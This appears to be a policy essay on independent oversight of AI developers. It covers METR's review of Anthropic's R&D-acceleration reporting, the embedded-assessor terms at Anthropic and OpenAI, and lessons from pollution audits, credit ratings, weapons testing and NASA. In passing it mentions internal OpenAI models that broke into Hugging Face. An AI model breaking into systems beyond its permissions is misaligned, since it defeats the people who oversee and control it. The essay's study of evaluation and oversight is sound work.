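More was at stake in the autumn, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. From mid-August to late October, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already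 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had also read a private version of the August report, which Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares with the public one. In public, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left readers with the wrong impression. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's review but left the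 comparison in.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its agreement with Anthropic allowed METR to say so, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

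Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a good argument that METR could hardly dismiss. Still, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to accept METR's interpretation of data they might have read differently.

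It's also hard to say which answer Anthropic wanted. Evidence of fast progress might please investors, and it supports the chief executive's call for the industry to slow down, but it raises questions about the company's safety thresholds. The finding most clearly against Anthropic's interest is that the public report understated the acceleration.

### The embedded assessments of autumn 2026

McCandlish described this work as separate from Anthropic's new embedded assessments, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed on 12 September 2026 to hosting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Agreeing on terms proved harder, and Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they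 feared leaking trade secrets. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

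Outsiders had already proposed terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from 18 September with over 100 signatories, asks for independent assessors with full editorial control, several assessors at each company, open methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Charnock and colleagues give more detail on how long assessments should last and how often assessors should report. Both documents involve interested parties. Transluce's chief executive and a METR staff member signed the letter, and two of its signatories, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, also worked on Charnock and colleagues' paper.

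| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo | OpenAI with Transluce | Outside proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December | Continuous (Charnock and colleagues) |
| Scope | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, minus customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods | Selected models and alignment tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Same access as senior staff doing comparable work (AI Evaluator Forum) |
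| Company approval to publish | No | No | No, but no results on internal-only models | No |
| Redaction | Narrow categories | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Narrow and time-limited |
| Can the assessor comment on redactions? | Yes, and dispute them publicly | Yes, and explain their effect | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions | Should state whether they are material |

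Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the proposals. Six METR employees have office space and company hardware, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds the model architecture because assessors may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share details where they really matter. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents most of METR from checking the evidence behind its own team's conclusions.

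Those rights don't extend to everyone Anthropic works with. NDTV describes three tiers. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, as METR did under some of its old agreements. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is now in the third. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after that review. It might base its decision only on the quality of the work, but SecureBio knows that the decision will follow its findings, and the Forum's letter rules out any reward that depends on what an assessor finds.

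OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

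METR's work at OpenAI is narrower in scope than METR proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish its findings.

Apollo's agreement has the most detailed rules on talking to OpenAI staff. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects to limits on access to staff because employees help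 assessors find their blind spots. She also objects that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also can't publish anything it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a safeguard was switched off for a week. Apollo would have to find records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not report what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and faulty memory. But it also gives the company the most control when there is no written record, and much of the pressure in the Dutch case came in conversation. The Dutch researcher's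 claim that her director wanted a finding removed, which he denies, probably couldn't have been published under this rule.

Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about it. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company in private, but the public will learn only about models already on the market.

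Some of this is defensible for a first attempt. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi argues that people should be glad OpenAI did this voluntarily but should also make clear that it has not kept Altman's commitment, which seems fair. The agreement protects Apollo by explicitly banning the deletion of findings because they are unfavourable, so OpenAI would have to break the agreement, not just stretch it, to remove a damaging conclusion. However, the company can still remove the evidence behind the conclusion if that evidence is confidential.

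Delays in publication are harder to judge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly accept such periods so that companies can repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. But some findings, such as a misleading safety claim, give attackers nothing to exploit, and delaying those mostly helps the company prepare its answer. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every quarter, which would limit how long a company could hold one up. They also want the developer to publish a response that lists which recommendations it will adopt.

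Even when an assessor has editorial control and the developer has only a narrow redaction right, the developer can decline to invite the assessor back. The Forum's letter asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. METR's donors already provide something like that funding, but they can't provide access. Amodei said Anthropic was making its commitment to embedded assessors unilaterally, so Anthropic could presumably end it the same way. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details. Transluce will therefore probably be writing its first report on OpenAI while it negotiates the terms of the second.

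## Does it help to change who chooses and pays the assessor?

Transluce would have less to lose from a critical first report if someone other than OpenAI decided whether it got a second contract. Regulators in other fields have tried to reduce clients' influence over their assessors. A few stopped clients from choosing their assessor, but most only restricted what the assessor could sell or how long it could work for the same client. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

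### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, the Gujarat High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to file an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to strike off an auditor for a false report, and barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

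*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that by 2009 regulators, auditors and plants all described the audit reports as unreliable. A plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile mill cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking the readings at all.

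The researchers and the regulator took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile mills. They chose about half at random (233 plants) for a new system that ran for two years, while the other 240 went on hiring and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
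- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, nearly twice the average of 24,000 that the other plants reported paying.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not the dates.
- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

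Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors did not know this might happen.

For airborne particles, the auditors hired by the plants reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors also placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the colleges found 19%. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. The most likely explanation is that the auditors wrote down a number that looked safe without measuring anything.

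The pattern held across the eight pollutants studied. The last row of this table is a rough calculation from the paper's estimates and assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
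| Share of auditors' "within the limit" readings that were false | 34% | 8% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. On the same assumption, a hired auditor was about 1.5 times as likely to report a "within the limit" reading if the plant really complied as if it didn't. Under the new system, an auditor was about 7 times as likely to do so. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 is about as weak as the one calculated earlier for a commissioner who dictates the answer half the time, while 7 is close to the ratio for an honest assessor.

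Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. So the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the new system. The forensic psychologists in Murrie's experiment each worked for only one side, whereas these firms reported differently depending on whether the plant had hired them.

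Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the fall at 28%. The fall came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly moved. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants, and it drops to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

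### Which part of the package worked?

Duflo and her co-authors could not separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test each one alone. They doubt that the parts would work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no back-checks can keep the extra money. Back-checks are less effective if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

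Some indirect evidence supports two parts of the new system, accuracy pay and back-checks. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at ordinary plants after a recent back-check at one of them. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or the central pool, the features most reformers want to copy.

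The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but they call the figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results might fade after two years, for instance if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

Gujarat's next steps were a partial test of this. The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, and the court agreed in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor officials choose, and plants pay a fixed price. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), from the research funder that supported the experiment, reports that on-site back-checks, which would have shown whether the random assignment and fixed price were working, had still not started four years later. Officials read the reports at their desks instead. A former official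 said the regulator had adopted the "practicable" suggestions first, and 3ie thinks that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the delay.

There is little evidence of how accurate the audits are now. *Other important issues*, a chapter in the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's May 2022 report on air pollution, examined 26 audits from 2017 to 2019. Their pollution readings did not match those from the regulator's inspections or from automatic monitors. That doesn't prove dishonesty, because emissions vary from day to day. The plants were also mostly large, unlike the mills in the experiment. The audits were not public, so nobody outside the system could compare them.

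India extended environmental auditing to the whole country in August 2025. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique by two law students, says the rules assign projects to auditors at random. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave the method of payment to later guidelines. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report normally prevails, provided it includes written reasons and a senior civil servant approves it. This protects against auditors who are too friendly to a plant, but it also lets the government overrule honest auditors, including when the state owns the plant.

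### When borrowers began paying for their own credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for the grades. In 1970 Moody's started charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For those four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

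Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The comparison with Moody's rules out the possibility that S&P's ratings rose because bonds in general had become safer. They rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved a typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest.

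The higher ratings that followed the switch to issuer payment were not necessarily wrong, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults, compared with agencies paid by investors. It attributes this to the private information that an agency can get through a contract with the issuer. On this explanation, S&P's ratings before 1974 were too harsh because it lacked that information.

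Both findings can be true, since a paying client may give an agency better information and also a reason to be generous. More recent evidence from India supports the second effect. Rating agencies there that also sold other services to a company rated its securities 0.3 notches higher than other agencies did, and companies that bought these services defaulted more often than others with the same rating. The argument about access matters for AI because developers hold nearly all the information an assessor needs. But access and payment come together in the ratings business only because the same contract provides both. A law could give an assessor access without letting the company pick or pay it.

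Having the user pay does not fully solve the problem either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of the investors who were paying, although the bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors. An investor who has bet against a company wants a low rating. Similarly, a government that wants to exclude a supplier, or an insurer that wants to charge more, would be a biased buyer of AI evaluations.

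### Why the United States did not assign credit ratings

The 2008 financial crisis led Congress to consider something close to the Gujarat design. Before the crisis, banks packaged risky mortgages into securities and shopped around for agencies that would give them the top rating. Senator Al Franken proposed that an independent body choose the agency for each new security of this kind. *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a summary by the law firm Chapman and Cutler, explains that the 2010 financial reform law required the SEC to study the idea and then implement it, unless the SEC decided that an alternative would serve investors better.

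SEC staff published the study in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, it compared an assignment system with two alternatives, expanding an existing programme that helps agencies rate securities whose issuers haven't hired them and changing how agencies earn their fees. The staff recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held on 14 May 2013, but the SEC never adopted an assignment system.

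The law made this easy by letting the SEC prefer another approach. The SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) was a staff study on which the commissioners had expressed no view, so none of them had to defend or reject the plan. Opponents also had serious arguments that an agency with guaranteed work has less reason to compete on quality, and that investors might think the government backs an assigned rating. Gujarat avoided the first problem by back-checking readings and paying for accuracy. But a rating agency's accuracy takes years to judge, because a bad rating looks the same as a good one until the borrower defaults.

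### Accounting after Enron

Congress reformed accounting after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, but it left the choice of auditor with the company. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions of dollars from consulting for it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most such services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems, to the listed companies they audit. They can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The act also gave that committee, made up of directors from outside management, the job of hiring the auditor.

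These rules remove much of the extra income that gave auditors a reason to please a client, and they make auditors somewhat more independent of the executives whose accounts they check. But auditors still fear losing the audit itself. The effect of the consulting ban is also hard to separate from that of other changes, because the same act introduced inspection of audit firms and heavier penalties for fraud.

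Compulsory rotation goes further by ending the relationship after a fixed number of years. Duflo and her co-authors note that three former SEC chairmen spoke in favour of it in 2002, but Congress only required the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years. Since 2016, the European Union has required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though countries may allow up to 20 if the company puts the work out to tender.

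The evidence on requiring companies to rotate audit firms is mixed. Italy has long made listed companies change firms after nine years. Corbella and colleagues found that audit quality improved after a change for clients of the smaller audit firms but not for clients of the four largest. Cameran and colleagues, also studying Italy, found lower quality in the first three years after a change and higher costs. South Korea required rotation from 2006 to 2010, and Kwon, Lim and Simnett found higher fees but no significant change in quality. A new firm brings a fresh view of the accounts but doesn't yet understand the business, and these two effects may roughly cancel out.

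Gujarat's experience with rotation is also discouraging. Its plants already had to change auditors after three years, yet a third of the compliant readings from the auditors they hired were false. Under rotation, the client still chooses the next auditor, so audit firms have a reason to be known as lenient. Rotation probably works better when someone other than the client makes that choice.

### Two laws that leave the hiring to the company

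The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, has the most detailed rules of this kind for technology companies. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. The company chooses the auditor, subject to these conditions:

- The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards.
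- The same organisation may not do these audits for more than ten consecutive years.
- The fee may not depend on the result.
- The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer its questions, and not obstruct or unduly influence the work.
- The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not positive, it must recommend measures, and the company has a month to say what it will do about them.

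The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential information, but regulators still get the complete version and the reasons for each removal, so they can check whether the platform used confidentiality to hide a bad finding. The platform also cannot lawfully refuse an auditor the data. This is better than the embedded assessments by invitation that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in 2026, where the developer sets the terms of access.

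Article 37 bans a fee that depends on this year's result, but nothing stops a platform from replacing an auditor whose opinion it disliked. An auditor that hopes to do the audit ten times can care much more about nine years of future fees than about a bonus on the first. Gujarat's old system had the same gap, because it had strict penalties on paper but let clients switch to another auditor.

Illinois has taken a similar approach to AI. Its Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, will require large developers of frontier models to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. Qualified professionals will audit the developers' assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Kalkar and colleagues. But the developer still hires the auditor, so a developer that dislikes its 2028 audit can look for a more lenient firm for 2029. The market will be small at first, and new firms hoping to win clients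 will be building their reputations with the companies they audit.

California takes almost the opposite approach. A law it passed in September 2026 creates an official status for independent verification organisations, which must show the state their expertise, independence and methods, but no developer has to use one. Official approval should keep out the worst assessors, but a company can still choose the most lenient approved one.

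### Proposals for AI: a clearinghouse and two kinds of fund

Several proposals for AI would take the choice of assessor away from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body, funded by voluntary company fees, that would accredit and oversee AI auditors and assign them to audits. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, want the leading companies to pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors. Kalkar and her co-authors would make payment compulsory. In their plan, one body would decide which assessors are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees, assign the work and pay for it.

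| Arrangement | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | Can the company stay out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central pool, at a fixed rate | Not legally, but about 30% of plants filed no report |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Random draw by software | Plant, at a fixed price | Not legally |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Company | Company | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | No, from 2028 |
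| Federation of American Scientists | Clearinghouse | Industry, through opt-in fees | Yes |
| Koivula and Tlaie | Fund | Industry pool, possibly with donations | Yes, unless a law requires payment |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Fund administrator | Industry, through compulsory fees | Not from paying |

Raising the money is the easiest part. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Based on the spending figures they used in 2025, which ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Large American companies pay audit fees in the same range, and a few contributions of that size would exceed the $71 million that METR raised from donors in six months.

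In other fields, companies already pay for reviews they don't control. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review of a financial firm, and the firm pays even if the regulator appoints the reviewer. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the US government and the motor industry, but one committee oversees its research and another reviews the results. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over deleted posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million. Meta can't take back the money already in the trust, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

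A bigger problem with a voluntary scheme is that a developer that expects a bad report can refuse to join, just as a company could leave METR's joint project without public notice. Even in Gujarat, where a plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, about three in ten plants did not file one, and the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were among them. An opt-in clearinghouse would probably attract the companies with the least to hide. Their reports might be accurate, but customers would learn little about the companies that stayed out.

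Voluntary schemes also can't guarantee the assessor access. In Gujarat, the law gave auditors access to factories, and they only needed to sample what came out of a pipe or a chimney. An AI assessor may need unreleased models, internal logs and permission to question staff. If a developer can refuse these, it keeps much of its control over the assessment, whoever picks the assessor. A fund would need a legal right of access like the one in Article 37.

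#### Too few assessors to draw from

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and those that volunteered for the new system offered to audit more plants than were available. In AI, only some of the few dozen evaluation organisations can examine a frontier developer's internal systems. Choosing at random from three candidates can still prevent a report from affecting who gets the next contract, because the previous assessor would have a one-in-three chance of being chosen again whatever it had reported. But the developer would have few different assessors over time. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shorten the list further, since the organisations with the most experience, such as METR, got much of it by working with the developers.

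A random draw could also pick an assessor without the necessary skill. By the earlier calculation, a "safe" report from a poor but unpressured assessor is worth about as little to readers as one from a skilled assessor whose answer the commissioner dictates half the time. Kalkar and her co-authors would have assessors bid with a written plan and compare costs only among those who meet the technical standard. That seems better for AI evaluations than a draw among everyone with a certificate, but it gives the people who judge the bids a lot of discretion.

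Duflo and her co-authors suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need a long time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. The same should hold for AI developers, whose safeguards take months to understand. A single, non-renewable assignment of perhaps three years would give the assessor time to learn without giving it a reason to please the company, although its staff could still hope for jobs there.

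#### Checking an assessor's accuracy

The Gujarat package also depended on back-checks, which are harder to do for AI. A second technician can measure particles in the same chimney ten days later and compare the two readings. Some AI evaluations allow a similar check. For example, an outside team could rerun a random fifth of an assessor's hacking tests on the same version of a model and compare the scores. But there is no simple measurement for whether a developer's risk report justifies its conclusion, or whether its agents could plausibly run without permission, so if a second assessor disagreed, it would be unclear whose judgment was better.

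Paying for accuracy is risky where nobody knows the right answer. Gujarat's bonus rewarded agreement with the back-check, whether the reading was high or low. Kalkar and her co-authors want no contingent payment, whether for favourable results or for finding more failures. They would pay assessors for completing agreed stages of the work and following their approved plan. This is sensible, but an assessor who follows the plan carelessly would get the same fee as one who follows it well. The proposal partly addresses this by reserving money for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies that pay nor the original assessor could veto. Gujarat's experience since 2015 suggests that such a reserve needs legal protection, because the regulator never got round to the repeat checks.

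#### Who might capture the body that assigns

Whoever chooses the assessor in place of the developer may also want a particular answer. The Federation of American Scientists points out that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and concludes that Congress should have private auditors do the testing under government oversight. But the clearinghouse it proposes would be a federal body that accredits the auditors and assigns their work, so a president who could influence it could influence every audit. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have the Commerce Department license the assessors. That department also contains the testing centre whose publications officials restricted in June.

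An industry fund has the opposite weakness. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers set up, should bring together the founding members and provide the first money. They want an independent nonprofit to run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. That would help, but the companies would still influence the rules on who qualifies as an assessor, and they could stop contributing if the fund became inconvenient.

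Kalkar and her co-authors go furthest in limiting this kind of influence. In their plan, members of the committee that assigns the work serve fixed terms and declare conflicts of interest. A developer could object to an assessor only by documenting a conflict or a lack of qualifications. Developers need that right, but they could use it to exclude the assessors who know them best. The administrator would also sit under the body that decides who is qualified, so anyone who captured that body might gain influence over the administrator too.

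Random assignment partly helps, because nobody can pressure a lottery. The committee could set a high technical standard, publish the list of assessors who meet it, and choose among them by public draw. Someone who wanted a favorable assessor would then have to change the list, which is slower and more visible than privately influencing the choice for one audit. If the list had only three names, though, removing one would be enough to change the odds.

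## Can assessors be kept separate from those who need the answer?

A public draw decides who does the work, but the chosen assessors still have bosses, budgets and careers. If any of these depends on someone who needs a particular answer, the draw does little to protect the evaluation. Governments faced this problem long before AI, in weapons testing, spaceflight, aviation, nuclear power and banking, and they separated assessors from those who needed the answer to very different degrees.

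### A weapons tester who reports to Congress

Before the US military buys a weapon in quantity, it runs operational tests, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions close to combat. By then the army, navy or air force has usually spent years and billions of dollars on the project. In the early 1980s the services largely ran these tests themselves. Members of Congress suspected that the tests were too easy and that lawmakers heard mostly the good results. In 1983, over the Pentagon's objections, Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation.

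The law separates the Director from the people who develop and buy weapons. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and must explain any dismissal to Congress. The Director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, without anyone else reviewing the reports first, and has no responsibility for the tests that engineers run during development. Congress also receives the Director's annual report, and the Secretary can comment on it but not change it. A major weapon can't enter full production until the Director has reported whether the tests were adequate and whether the results showed that the weapon would work in combat. The manufacturer's staff can't take part in the tests, except in jobs they would also do in a war.

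Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, studied 13 weapons programmes in *Impact of DOD's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (1997) and concluded that the Director's oversight had made testing more thorough and realistic. They thought the Director's independence and direct access to Congress were central to this. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how the same weapons would have fared without the office. The services' usual complaint is that the office adds cost and delay. In *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), the same auditors found significant disputes in only 42 of the 454 programmes overseen since 2010, and most of the disputes they examined closely had added little to the cost or schedule. Disputes may be rare because the services now plan better tests, knowing the Director will look at them, or because the Director rarely challenges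 them hard.

The Director can't stop a purchase, though. The Pentagon did not approve full production of the F-35 fighter until March 2024, partly because operational testing took years longer than planned. By then the manufacturer had delivered nearly a thousand aircraft under the rules for early, limited production. The Director's criticism was public throughout, so Congress knew about it when it funded the aircraft.

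In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its former size, and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law didn't require, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. CNN, citing unnamed officials, linked the cuts partly to the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the president's missile shield. If that is right, the Secretary weakened the office partly because of a test that had not yet happened. Either way, the cuts exposed a gap in the 1983 design. Congress had protected the Director's reports from editing and the Director from quiet dismissal, but the Secretary could still decide how many people the office had to check tests. An office with half the staff will miss more defects, so its reports will be more favorable even if no one edits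 them.

The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, which has no statute behind it, lacks even the protections that survived.

### Separating engineers from the launch schedule

NASA tried to create a similar separation inside one organisation, which makes it a closer model for an AI developer's own safety staff. On 16 January 2003, foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers asked three times for images of the wing in orbit, and managers turned the requests down or let them drop. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

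The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle programme's managers were responsible for cost, schedule and safety together, and were working towards a February 2004 deadline for a section of the space station. The safety staff who were supposed to check the programme depended on it for much of their funding. The managers also expected worried engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally the programme had to show that it was safe. The board recommended a technical authority that would own the engineering requirements and have to approve any exception to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

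After trying one version of this separation, NASA settled in 2006 on two chains of command that meet only at the top. One runs through the programme managers, who control money and deadlines. The other runs through engineers, safety specialists and doctors, who get their authority from the Administrator and their funding from outside the programme. A manager who wants to depart from a technical requirement needs the second chain's agreement. If they can't agree, both sides take the dispute up a level at a time, as far as the Administrator if necessary.

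The arrangement was soon tested. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declared themselves "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because foam might still come off part of the tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, launched anyway, and the shuttle returned safely. Neither man appealed, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle was damaged.

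That is weak evidence about who was right on the foam, but better evidence about the structure. In 2003 the engineers' doubts never reached anyone with the power to act on them, whereas in 2006 the Administrator had to overrule two named officials on the record and take responsibility for it. The separation stopped a programme manager from settling the question before the Administrator heard it, though it didn't determine the decision. A chief executive at an AI developer could set up the same two reporting chains without a new law. Outsiders would still have to trust the chief executive, because both chains would end there.

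### When the manufacturer's employees do the regulator's work

In American aircraft certification, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees carry out many of its checks and approve designs on its behalf. At Boeing, a unit of employees did this work while on Boeing's payroll and under Boeing managers.

The regulator says it delegates because it doesn't have enough people. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The manufacturer's engineers also know the aircraft best. Some form of delegation has existed for decades, and flying became extremely safe during that time.

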